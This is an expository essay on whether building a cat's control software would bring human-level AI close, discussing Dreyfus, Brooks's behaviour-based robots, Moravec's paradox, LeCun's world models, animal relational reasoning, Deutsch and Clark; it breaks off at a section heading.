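Dreyfus (2007) argues in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that people and animals avoid the problem because they don't search through stored facts. They have bodies and needs, and they learn from experience to see a situation in terms of what it invites them to do. A teacher in a stuffy classroom feels drawn to open a window and ignores the chalk dust in the corners. Similarly, a hungry cat would attend to a rustle behind the skirting board and ignore the pattern on the wallpaper.

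Dreyfus found a possible mechanism in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded brain activity in alert, moving rabbits. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food, such as a carrot. Neurons that were active together in its olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that handles smell, then form stronger connections, and the change is larger if the carrot satisfied the rabbit's need. When the rabbit is hungry again and meets a similar smell, the whole bulb becomes chaotically active and then moves towards one of several stable patterns, called attractors, as a ball rolls towards the bottom of a bowl.

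The attractor reflects what carrots have meant to this rabbit, and it prepares the rabbit to eat the carrot or carry it off. If that goes badly, the brain switches to a different attractor. Success changes how sensitive the olfactory bulb is to later smells, and learning a new smell slightly shifts the patterns for all the others. The rabbit therefore never has to look up the fact that carrots are edible and then decide whether that fact is relevant.

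Freeman programmed this model on a digital computer. He thought this was possible because the brain switches between distinct patterns, which numbers can represent. Dreyfus welcomed the program as a possible step towards a better kind of AI, so he can hardly have thought that computers could not reproduce what a rabbit's brain does. The model was incomplete, since Freeman did not claim to know in detail how stronger connections produce attractors. Dreyfus suggested adding reinforcement learning to explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot. In this procedure, which AI researchers also use to train programs, a system learns to expect rewards and adjusts its actions accordingly.

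Dreyfus's remaining objection is about bodies. Things matter to people because of their needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and culture, so a program would need a detailed model of all these before anything could matter to it in the same way. He thought this had no chance of happening for humans. A cat's program would need to model hunger, fear, tiredness, whiskers and a flexible spine, but not culture, and an embodied model could supply the body. For a cat, then, the objection is a description of what to build and a reason to expect difficulty, which makes it an objection to step 3.

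Dreyfus predicts that programs without a body and needs will fail to notice what matters when circumstances change, and his view does not depend on forecasting what an individual rabbit will do. In one of his examples, a jockey's recent quarrel with the horse's owner might suddenly matter to someone betting on a race. Language models have no bodies, yet they can explain why such a quarrel might affect a race. For knowledge expressed in words, this counts against his diagnosis, but it is weak evidence about catching mice. The evidence against him would be much stronger if a program without a body learned to control a cat's body in unfamiliar places, without anything that worked like hunger or fear.

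### Gödel's theorem and animals that do no mathematics

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose defends an argument that no computer could reproduce human thought. The argument goes back to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, and *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his 1961 version. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic contains statements that it cannot prove but that people can see to be true. Lucas argued that every machine is an instance of some formal system, so if he could see the truth of a statement that the machine's system couldn't prove, he could not be that machine. According to *Integral Biomathics*, Penrose claims to have proved on similar grounds that nobody can mechanise human thought.

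The weak point is the assumption that the system is consistent. A person can be sure that the unprovable statement is true only by being sure that the system never contradicts itself, and nobody could check that for a system as complicated as a human brain. People also make mistakes. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes a passage from the 1940s in which Turing had already replied that the argument requires a machine that makes no errors, and that intelligence does not require this.

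Even if Penrose is right about mathematicians, his argument does not apply directly to cats, because it depends on a person recognising that a certain statement of arithmetic is true, and no cat, fly or worm does that. Penrose also thinks that the physics of the brain includes something no computer can reproduce. If so, a cat's neurons might share it, but Gödel's theorem supports this idea only through the case of human mathematics. To undermine step 1, someone would have to find such physics in a cat's neurons and show that it affects behaviour.

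## The view that the animal is most of the way to the human

Some researchers think that software that could control a cat could exist, and that finding it would be most of the work of finding human-level software. They think the hard part of intelligence is seeing, moving and staying alive in a changing world, which cats and people both do. In their view, language and reasoning appeared late in evolution and should be comparatively quick to add, so step 4 of the argument would be short.

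### One whole animal

In his comment *Why Not the Whole Iguana?* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that AI researchers model one whole simple creature. At the time, they mostly modelled parts of human thought, such as playing chess.

A single skill is easier to model than it looks, because the programmer decides what goes in and what comes out. A chess program can receive the position as a list of pieces and squares, and a person can move the pieces for it, so the programmer doesn't have to work out how to recognise a pawn in poor light or pick it up without knocking over other pieces. The builder of a whole creature has to solve problems like these as well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that everything such a system knows has to come in through its sensors and all its goals have to come out as movement, so any short-cut the designer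 takes affects how well it performs.

### Brooks's timeline

Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also had an evolutionary reason for starting with animals. He gives the dates below, and the last column follows from them.

| Arrival | Years ago, according to Brooks | Share of the time since the first cells that still lay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 100% |
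| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 16% |
| Insects | 450 million | 13% |
| Reptiles | 370 million | 11% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 7% |
| Primates | 120 million | 3% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 0.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 0.07% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 0.0005% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | 0.0001% |

Brooks infers that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defines that essence as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He argues that this must be the harder part because evolution spent most of its time on it.

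At least one of Brooks's dates is wrong. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the brains of human ancestors began their fourfold expansion only about 2.5 million years ago, so humans cannot have had roughly their present form by then. The correction strengthens Brooks's argument, because it leaves even less time for the human part of evolution.

A more serious problem is that much of the timeline has little to do with animals. About 84% of it had passed before the first fish appeared, and an engineer doesn't have to invent the living cell to write a cat's software. If we count from the first vertebrates instead, the first mammals appeared after 55% of the time had passed, and the immediate predecessors of the great apes after 97%. The argument is therefore strong for an animal close to an ape but much weaker for an early mammal, and a cat is presumably somewhere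 in between.

### A robot that collected drinks cans

Brooks also had a method for building the animal part. His *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) describes how earlier mobile robots sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route inside the model and then moved. These robots were extremely slow, even though they had the most powerful computers available and worked in places that had been at least partly prepared for them, where almost nothing moved. Perception and model-building took much of the computing, and planning and acting relatively little. One, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

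Brooks's robots had no central model. Their programs consisted of layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it. In the robot Allen, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, and the push weakened with the square of the distance:

**F** = −Σ **u**ᵢ / *r*ᵢ²

Here *r*ᵢ is the distance to the object that produced echo *i*, and **u**ᵢ is the direction towards it. If the total push was large enough, Allen moved in the direction of **F**. A second layer set a random heading about every ten seconds, and a third steered it towards distant parts of the room. A higher layer could override some of the signals in the layers below, an arrangement Brooks called subsumption. The lower layers kept running, so Allen still avoided obstacles while it wandered.

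A more ambitious robot, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT and took empty drinks cans from people's desks. Jonathan Connell's *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (1988) describes the controller for its arm, which consisted of 15 small programs, or behaviours, running on eight simple processors.

To collect a can, Herbert used a laser system to find an object of about the right shape, and drove until its arm was in front of the object. The arm's behaviours started when they detected that the wheels had stopped, without any signal from the laser system that it had found a can. One behaviour raised the hand and moved it out from the body. Another lowered it until switches on the fingertips touched the desk. The contact triggered a third behaviour, which lifted the hand again, and a fourth, which moved it forwards and slightly down. The hand hopped along the desk in this way until it came near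 something.

Two infrared beams crossed about 5 cm in front of the hand. If either beam detected an object, a behaviour moved the hand forwards. If the object was at the point where the beams crossed, another behaviour with higher priority moved the hand straight up. Together they raised the hand to the top of the can and then moved it forwards, so that the can passed between the downward-pointing fingers. When the can interrupted a beam between the fingers, one behaviour closed them and another stopped the arm so that the hand wouldn't overshoot while they closed. Stopping the arm triggered a further behaviour, which lifted the can almost as high as the arm could reach and drew it back. The last behaviour parked the arm close to the body.

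Connell originally wrote the parking behaviour for an arm that was stuck. It turned out to be useful for bringing back cans, because an arm that has just grasped a can has also stopped moving. The arm's controller contained no plan for collecting a can and no detailed description of a can. The hand closed on whatever came between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would continue from there.

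These robots needed much less machinery than an observer might have guessed. Squirt, a 50-gram robot, hid in the dark and crept out towards places where it had heard noises, and its whole control program took up 1,300 bytes. But this doesn't show that a cat's program would be short. Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem, and Herbert's arm already had 15. He also admitted that he was relying on the hope that simple behaviour in messy settings would extend to sophisticated tasks, just as his rivals were relying on the hope that sophisticated reasoning in very simple settings would extend to messy ones.

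### From insects to a two-year-old

Brooks's group planned to build insects, then an iguana, then a cat and then, if the cat went well, a human. Joanna Bryson, who worked on the project as a graduate student, recalls the plan in *The attentional spotlight* (2006). The group built robots with some of the abilities of insects. But during a sabbatical in 1992, after a difficult tenure case, Brooks decided he had the energy for only one more major fight, and he skipped the iguana and the cat. The next robot, Cog, would be a humanoid, though Brooks aimed for a two-year-old to make it easier.

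Dennett joined the Cog project, even though it skipped building an iguana first. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (1995), he writes that the team wanted Cog to behave like an infant and eventually like an adult, with language, curiosity and friendship. They meant to get there by "more of the same", adding layers of complexity as evolution had done. Dennett also judged that existing robots were no more sophisticated than single-celled organisms. Cog's cameras could already turn towards a person who entered the room and follow them, which people found unsettling, but Dennett described its eyes as still unseeing.

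According to Bryson, Cog had never come near its builders' goals by 2006. She blames perception and memory. Interpreting camera images takes a lot of stored knowledge, but a module in Brooks's original design could remember only which of a few listed states it was in. A two-year-old was a particularly bad target for such a design, because children of that age are still forming their basic categories and so must be storing a lot of experience that they can't yet sort. Bryson suspects that a skilled adult is more like one of Brooks's robots than a two-year-old is.

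Cog is not a good test of whether the animal is most of the way to the human, because nobody built the animal first. Supporters can blame its problems on the missing stages, and critics can say that more work of the same kind would never have produced a person. But the project had trouble with perception and memory, which a cat needs too. That fits Brooks's claim about where the difficulty lies, though it counts against his method of dealing with it. Dennett doubted that the designs that suit insects and simple animals would be enough for mature human thought. He expected language to make a large difference, starting with infants' babbling and talking to themselves.

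### Whether evolution's time measures difficulty

The main objection to the timeline is that the time a trait took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Evolution has no goal, and a change may take a very long time because the right mutations are rare, because the halfway stages bring no advantage, or because the change isn't useful in the animal's surroundings. None of this affects how hard the result is to program. No animal has evolved wheels, for example, yet people make them easily. Brooks himself warned that evolved nervous systems are patched together from earlier ones and may be "terribly suboptimal", so copying them too closely could be a distraction. An engineer might therefore reproduce a cat's abilities in far fewer steps than evolution took.

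A step that was quick for evolution might also be slow for an engineer. Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* reports that Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein count five major changes in the computational capacity of brains over about a billion years. If some of these changes reorganised the brain instead of just enlarging it, brains could have changed a lot in a short time. Evolution also extends brains without any understanding of them, through trial and error in huge numbers of living animals. People who had copied a cat's brain without understanding it could not extend it so easily.

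Brooks considers another possible reading of his timeline, that evolution sped up because symbols had appeared. In that case, symbols were the key invention and AI researchers can skip the earlier stages. He replies that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his did, because the symbols didn't match what the robots' sensors and motors could do. That is a good reason not to skip the earlier stages when building a robot, but a weaker one for a task like proving theorems, where the symbols are there from the start. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh also replied to Brooks that much of human activity depends on concepts.

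The best reply to the main objection comes from engineers' experience. Hans Moravec, who had worked on the Stanford Cart, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The slow robots of the time fit the pattern, since they used far more computing for seeing than for planning.

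Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had improved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people are extremely good at them without noticing. Abstract thought is much more recent, and people are probably not very good at it. On this account, the timeline need only show how refined a skill has become, and so how much a machine must do to equal it, rather than how hard the skill was for evolution to invent.

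The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a similar point in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He says that solving integrals, which science fiction writers once imagined as a test of a robot's intelligence, is hard for people but not especially hard for computers, and that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

Moravec's observation also has an explanation that doesn't involve evolution. People can state the rules of chess and calculus, but they can't state how they recognise a shelf, and von Neumann had noticed the same about triangles. Programmers in 1988 had to write most of the rules down, so they automated the tasks with known rules first. If this is the real reason, the observation applies more to writing programs than to training them, and perception might become much easier once a learning procedure can find the rules. Some recent human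 skills would also be as hard to program as seeing, because nobody can fully state the rules for telling a good joke or reading a contract sensibly.

### LeCun's house cat

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, applies the argument to language models. These are programs that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his arithmetic from that February. He gives a house cat about 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each:

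800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion synapses

LeCun treats a synapse as equivalent to a parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models, reportedly combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. By this count, it was already the size of a cat's brain. But LeCun said a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some extent, all much better than the largest language models. He concluded that AI lacked some big idea, so he rejected the view that complexity is the only obstacle.

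This argument is weakest where it treats a synapse as equivalent to a parameter. Language Log notes that a synapse, together with the branching cells it connects, is a much more complicated system than a parameter. If one synapse is equivalent to a hundred parameters, GPT-4 was about a hundred times smaller than a cat's brain, and size could explain some of the difference. But the cat has its abilities however synapses are counted, and LeCun has a specific proposal about what produces them.

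He thinks that the missing idea is a world model, a program that predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action. If *s*(*t*) is the state of the world and *a*(*t*) is an action that the system might take, a world model *f* gives:

*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

The system can apply *f* repeatedly to predict where a series of actions would lead, and choose the series that ends closest to its goal. A cat with such a model could compare several jumps to a shelf without making any of them. LeCun thinks the model must also ignore most details. Nobody can predict every pixel of a future video frame, and a cat about to jump needs to know whether the shelf is clear but can ignore the grain of the wood. His design, JEPA, learns a simplified description of its input and makes its predictions in those terms.

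One program of this kind, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data. Its developers' abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, reports 77.3% accuracy on a test of recognising movements. On a test of predicting what people in kitchens would do next, the program scored 39.7% with five guesses allowed, better than earlier programs designed for that task. Both tests involve only watching video, while a cat also has to act on its predictions with its own body.

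In December 2025, Fortune described LeCun's plans for a new company, AMI Labs, which would build AI with an understanding of physics, lasting memory and the ability to plan. By the following April it had raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In that lecture LeCun called existing AI systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. Speaking in Paris that summer, he said there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he also said machines still couldn't do what a ten-year-old, or even a cat, can do.

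LeCun makes a weaker claim than Brooks. In a 2023 post, he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached the level of humans, which leaves open how much work would remain after the cat. Even this order is open to question, because language models can write code and pass the bar exam, as LeCun accepts, but can't control a cat's body. He could still be right that a machine needs a cat's abilities before it can do the full range of what people do.

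He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he told Manyika that this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. At Brown University he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. He expected the rest to be harder than people think, because it had been throughout the previous 70 years of AI.

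## The view that an animal's program would reveal little about a human's

People who hold this view deny step 4, the claim that a human differs from a cat only in degree. They think people have an ability that other animals lack, or have very little of, so a finished cat program would do little to solve the human part of the problem. They disagree about what that ability is.

### A jigsaw and a tea tray

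Brooks thought that most intelligent behaviour, including most of what people do, needs no concepts. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agrees that a startling amount of behaviour is possible without them, but argues that there is a limit.

Such behaviour is enough to solve a jigsaw puzzle. The player doesn't have to plan, because a piece that fits properly now will never get in the way of a later one. If five pieces all look possible, the player can try one and see where it fails to fit, which shows what to look for in the others. The puzzle takes careful looking but little reasoning. Similarly, a robot might recognise every door in a building by finding a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the correct relation. It wouldn't need the concept of a door as long as it stayed upright and nobody fitted a new kind of door.

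In making tea for guests, pouring and stirring are like the jigsaw, and Kirsh thinks a robot of Brooks's type could manage them. But somebody has to work out beforehand whether there are enough cups, biscuits and water for everyone. When the plates go on a tray, the right place for the first one depends on how many things are still to come, how well they stack and whether the arrangement will stay steady on the walk to the parlour. Unlike a jigsaw piece, a plate that fits now may leave no room for the teapot. The person can't see this by looking at the tray, so they have to remember, predict or ask someone.

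Kirsh thinks concepts make such tasks manageable. On this account, someone who has a concept can find what many cases share and combine it with other things. Someone with the concept of red understands that apples and paint can both be red, and can consider whether some other object might be red too. Concepts therefore let people think about arrangements that don't exist yet, such as a full tray.

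They also help with perception, learning and control. An animal retracing its steps sees every landmark from behind, so a stored snapshot from the outward journey won't match. The animal needs a record that doesn't depend on where it was standing. In learning, a robot hand that finds drinks cans by a red streak and a shiny curved surface can't use those cues to recognise a coffee cup. A more abstract description would show what the two objects have in common. Brooks's robot Herbert depended less on such details, but it still had only one way of approaching an object.

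To illustrate control, Kirsh imagines a household robot whose wants build up like electric charge. When it opens the fridge, it takes whatever satisfies its strongest want. Such a robot could never turn down a dull breakfast for the sake of a five-course lunch, because that would require comparing food it can see with food it can't.

This argument works better against an insect than against a cat. Kirsh says that praying mantises certainly have no concepts, that chimpanzees certainly do, and that dogs may have elements of them. Cats are presumably similar to dogs in this respect. A cat that waits at one end of a sofa for a mouse that ran in at the other is acting on something it can't see. A program that did this would contain some of what Kirsh finds missing from Brooks's robots, and researchers could inspect the program to see how it worked.

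A cat's program would not show how people follow a recipe or take advice. Kirsh suggests that people's higher mental skills may have developed so quickly because language let them store precise information and pass it on. Brooks took the short human period at the end of his evolutionary timeline as a sign that the last part is easy. If Kirsh is right, that period was short because a process much faster than genetic evolution had begun.

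### When a first step counts as progress

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first step fallacy" for the assumption that early success at a task puts the researcher on the way to completing it. Dreyfus used the idea against several generations of AI researchers. In his example, someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing.

The climber is getting higher, so steady progress on some measure isn't enough to justify extrapolation. Extrapolation is fair when the remaining work is more of the same operation. A crew that has dug one kilometre of a ten-kilometre tunnel can reasonably estimate the rest if surveyors have found the same rock all the way. The estimate fails if there is an underground river at kilometre six, and digging the first kilometre wouldn't reveal it.

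A team trying to copy a brain can map the next piece the same way once it can map a small one, and human neurons are cells of the same general type as a cat's. The work might become unaffordable, but the team has some basis for estimating what it would take. Writing a program is different, because each new ability may require a new idea. Brooks's group listed animals in order of sophistication, but that doesn't show that the methods for one animal will work for the next.

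Evolution provides some evidence that a path exists from an animal's program to a human's, since it produced people from early mammals through small changes. But cats and people descend from an earlier mammal that was neither, so a programmer who started with a finished cat program might have to undo part of it.

The fallacy is a reason to treat early success as weak evidence of eventual success, but it doesn't show that the approach will fail. Dreyfus went further and saw no reason to think that researchers were making any progress towards AI. His conclusion doesn't follow from the fallacy, and what programs can now do has made it very hard to believe.

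### Relations between relations

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues against Darwin's claim that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. According to the paper, animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another or two things looking the same, but only people reason about how such relations are themselves related.

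Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. They are matching the roles of occupant and home, since neither the animals nor their homes look alike. Penn and colleagues argue that this ability to separate a role from whatever fills it is necessary but not sufficient for language, for reasoning about hidden causes and for understanding other minds.

Many animals pass a test that seems to require it. In relational matching, an animal that sees two identical pictures, AA, has to choose BB and not CD. If it sees EF, it has to choose GH and not JJ. The pictures in the correct answer are always new, so the animal can only match the relation. But it could also succeed by judging how varied each display is. One measure of variety is entropy:

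*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the proportion of pictures of type *i*. Any number of identical pictures gives *H* = 0. Two different pictures give *H* = 1, and sixteen give *H* = 4.

Penn and colleagues describe an experiment by Fagot and colleagues that separates the two explanations. Two baboons and two people were trained to match displays of 16 icons, which were either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the researchers then cut the sample from 16 icons to two, the people's performance barely changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. The entropy explanation predicts this, because the entropy for "same" was still 0 while the entropy for "different" had dropped from 4 to 1, which is harder to distinguish from 0.

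This evidence comes from only two baboons, but other results are consistent with it. Baboons in another study had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 further trials before they could reliably judge whether two new objects belonged to the same category. It is hard to see why they would need so many if they already had a general idea of sameness.

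Some birds have since done much better. In *Crows spontaneously exhibit analogical reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues tested two hooded crows. The birds first learned to look at a card on a middle cup and find food under whichever of two side cups had the same card, as Wasserman explains in *Crows Understand Analogies*. They were never trained to match relations, yet when the researchers gave them pairs of pictures, they chose the pair whose pictures were related in the same way.

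Penn and colleagues had already answered a similar point about chimpanzees by noting that two identical pictures still differ in entropy from two different ones. That reply is less convincing for pairs than for large displays, because with only two pictures, entropy is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, so detecting entropy is almost the same as detecting sameness. Their stronger objection is that the two pictures in a pair have interchangeable roles, whereas a bird and its nest do not, so even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that crows understand the analogy that children do.

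Experience may also explain part of the gap. Wasserman (2008), replying to Penn and colleagues in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody knows which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might do better. Consistent with this, a later review by Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, proposes that the crows' success may depend on earlier practice with a wide variety of identity tasks. But Penn and colleagues note that even chimpanzees, dolphins and parrots that have had years of intensive teaching from people still fall far short of an ordinary child.

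Another reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), says that the gap looks sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. Penn and colleagues agree that there would be no gap if every organism that had ever lived were still alive. This matters less to a programmer than to a biologist. The extinct species show that small steps can lead from apes to people, but a programmer can study only living animals and still has to find out what those steps added.

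### Explanations and 40 megabytes

Deutsch, whose principle about universal computers supports step 1, rejects step 4. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argues that people are the only animals that can create new explanations, which they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Citing Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, he says that apes learn useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. The LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks* quotes a passage from the longer version in which he calls the human ability "qualitatively different" from everything else that physical systems do. On this view, better animal programs would bring nobody closer to a human one. He makes a similar point about software in general in Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, where he says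 that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

Some birds make the boundary less clear. In a commentary on Penn and colleagues, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton describe an experiment in which rooks had to get food out of a tube containing two traps. The birds learned to avoid a trap that held the food. They also learned that food could safely pass over a trap with a raised floor, or fall through one with no floor. The experimenters then offered both safe versions together, but changed the apparatus so that only one still worked. In one problem, they blocked the ends of the tube, so food that passed over the raised floor got stuck. In the other, they lowered the apparatus so that food couldn't get out after falling through the trap with no floor. One of the seven rooks, Guillem, made no errors on one problem and was right 90% of the time on the other.

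An explanation makes that kind of success possible, because the birds' earlier rewards didn't favour either option. But it was one bird, and it may have had a good sense of how solid objects move without any explanation of why. Deutsch has not offered a test that would settle such cases. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he now says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they would test software. This also makes his claim about apes harder to check.

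He sees this difference in kind as a reason for hope. He argues that because people can create explanations and apes can't, the information for doing so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that the answer can't be very difficult, and that only one idea may be missing.

The differences are few only in comparison with the whole genome. Geneticists who compared humans and chimpanzees in 2005 found about 35 million places where a single letter differed, out of roughly 3 billion. Recording which letters differ, and what each one changes to, takes about 330 million bits, or 40 megabytes. That is more than 30,000 times the size of the program that ran Brooks's robot Squirt. Most of the differences probably have no effect on the brain, so the amount that matters could be far smaller, but the comparison alone doesn't show that the difference amounts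 to one idea.

The differences are also more like a patch than a recipe. A patch is a short file that updates a program already on the computer. A few lines can add an important feature, but they are useless without the original program. In the same way, the human changes to the genome act on an ape's developing brain. If Deutsch is right that they contain little information, then anyone who had the chimpanzee's program would have nearly all of the human one, measured in bits. His argument therefore fits poorly with the view that an animal's program would be of little use. Such a program may well reveal nothing about how explanation works, yet the explaining part may still need it to run.

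Some of the information may not be in the DNA. Penn and colleagues quote Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy's suggestion that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. If so, DNA gives people the ability to absorb a culture, and much of the remaining information comes from that culture.

### Words, tags and burrows

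The philosopher Andy Clark develops this last possibility, starting with the mole cricket. Males sing to attract mates, but crickets are so small that most of the effort is wasted. At most 5% of the muscle power an ordinary field cricket spends on singing becomes sound. Clark (2005) reports in *Beyond the Flesh* that one species of mole cricket reaches 34%, because it digs a burrow in the shape of a horn and sings from inside. The species only had to evolve the habit of digging, chirping and adjusting the burrow until the sound was right, rather than a horn in its body.

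Clark thinks that words, diagrams and models do for human thought what the burrow does for the song. An architect can look at a sketch of a building that doesn't exist yet and move the walls in it. This uses ordinary skills of seeing and handling things, which a cat also has. The sketch also removes the time pressure that a cat faces in catching a mouse, because the walls on paper stay where they are until the architect moves them.

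An experiment with chimpanzees gives some idea of how much symbols can change what an animal is able to do. One chimpanzee pointed at one of two bowls of fruit, and another chimpanzee got that bowl. The first chimpanzee did best by pointing at the smaller amount, but the animals couldn't do it. When the experimenters replaced the fruit with numerals that the chimpanzees had learned, the chimpanzees succeeded. Clark argues that the numerals freed them from the pull of the food.

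In another study, chimpanzees learned to use plastic tags for "same" and "different", and could then solve the relational matching task with pairs. If an animal thinks of a red square tag whenever it sees two identical objects, it only has to notice that one red square matches another. But the comparison group was tiny. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie, in another commentary on Penn and colleagues, report that four chimpanzees with symbol training passed and that one without it failed. Penn and colleagues cite a different study in which three orangutans and a gorilla passed a similar test without symbols, so tags may help, but apes evidently don't always need them.

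The evidence from people is better. Experimenters hid something in a room where the lengths of the walls narrowed the hiding place to two places, and the colour of a wall showed which was right. Rats and very young children, once disoriented, used only the lengths and searched both places. Children solved the problem if their own speech combined the two types of information, as in "to the right of the long green wall". General measures of intelligence didn't predict which children would succeed. Adults lost the ability while repeating speech they heard through headphones, but kept it while clapping along to a rhythm that was at least as demanding.

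If Clark is right, a cat's program could have much in common with a person's and still reveal little about what people achieve, because much of the difference between cats and people would lie outside the brain. A perfect copy of a newborn human brain would also reveal little, because it would need years among people, books and tools before it could do a person's intellectual work.

Penn and colleagues think this leaves out the most important part. Kittens grow up surrounded by human speech and never learn to talk, and no animal has learned the grammar of a human language despite decades of teaching. Something inside people must allow them to use these aids. It also seems to survive the loss of language. One man with brain damage could no longer produce or understand sentences and had no words left for beliefs or wants, but he still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning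 about causes and other people's minds. He had, however, learned a language before he lost it. Clark could accept some inner difference, since he allows for a special genetic program and says only that it may be surprisingly small.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The inner difference, whatever it is, is not obvious from cell counts. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid and count the cell nuclei in samples of it. They found that brain size increases faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because its neurons are bigger too. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as large. The human brain has roughly the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size, so in a 2009 review Herculano-Houzel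 called it a scaled-up primate brain.

This is the best evidence for step 4, and it fits an argument in AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. Human intelligence evolved in a fairly short time by a partly random process, so the paper argues that it probably started from methods not very different from those of mammals in general. But the finding is about primates, not cats, and it suggests that a person is more like a large monkey than a large cat. Neuron counts also leave out how the neurons connect, and two brains with the same number of neurons could run very different programs.

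Penn and colleagues doubt that a bigger brain is enough to produce the ability to reason about relations, partly because that ability was hard to build into a model. Hummel and Holyoak's model, LISA, reasons about relations with a network of simple units. The network has to keep a role, such as "lover", separate from whatever fills it, such as "John", and still join the two for as long as the thought lasts. LISA does this by making the units for both active at the same moment. Because getting a network to do this was hard, Penn and colleagues infer that evolution is unlikely to have produced the ability as a by-product of a bigger brain. This is only weak evidence, because evolution may easily reach a design that people struggle to think of, or there may be a simpler design.

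Even if the human brain is only an enlarged animal brain, the increase in size could still have produced a sharp change in ability. Gordon Burghardt's commentary on Penn and colleagues borrows the philosopher Mortimer Adler's example of water, which cools gradually and then turns into ice. Small changes in wiring can also have large effects, as in Kleene's self-exciting neuron, which counting cells would not reveal.

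Culture could produce a leap from an even smaller change. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what its parents knew and discovers an amount *c* for itself. Its knowledge will eventually settle at:

*K* = *c* / (1 − *r*)

Knowledge levels off at 2*c* if *r* is 0.5, at 10*c* if *r* is 0.9, and at 100*c* if *r* is 0.99. If nothing is lost, it grows without limit. Nobody has measured these quantities for apes or people, and real knowledge doesn't add up so neatly. But the arithmetic shows how two equally inventive species could end up with very different amounts of knowledge because one is slightly better at learning from others.

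A leap in ability between animals and humans would not prevent anyone from copying a human brain. An accurate enough copy of a person would, by Deutsch's own principle, create explanations even if its makers did not know how. But the leap is the main problem for anyone writing human-level software, and a cat's software would at most supply what came before the leap.

A cat's software would also allow an experiment that nobody can do with a living cat. If the software included the rules by which the brain grows, researchers could give a simulated kitten many more neurons of the same types and raise it among people who talked to it. If the kitten began to use words as a child does, the number of neurons would account for most of the difference between cats and humans. If it became an unusually good hunter but never learned to use words, researchers would have to look for another explanation.

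## Whether complete data on a small nervous system yields its program

Step 3 of the argument is that people and their tools could obtain an animal's program. Nobody can test this on a cat, because nobody has anything close to complete measurements of a cat's brain. Researchers have come much closer with a computer chip, a circuit of about ten neurons that drives a lobster's stomach, and a worm with 302 neurons. These smaller systems give some idea of how much of a program such measurements can reveal.

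### A chip with nothing hidden

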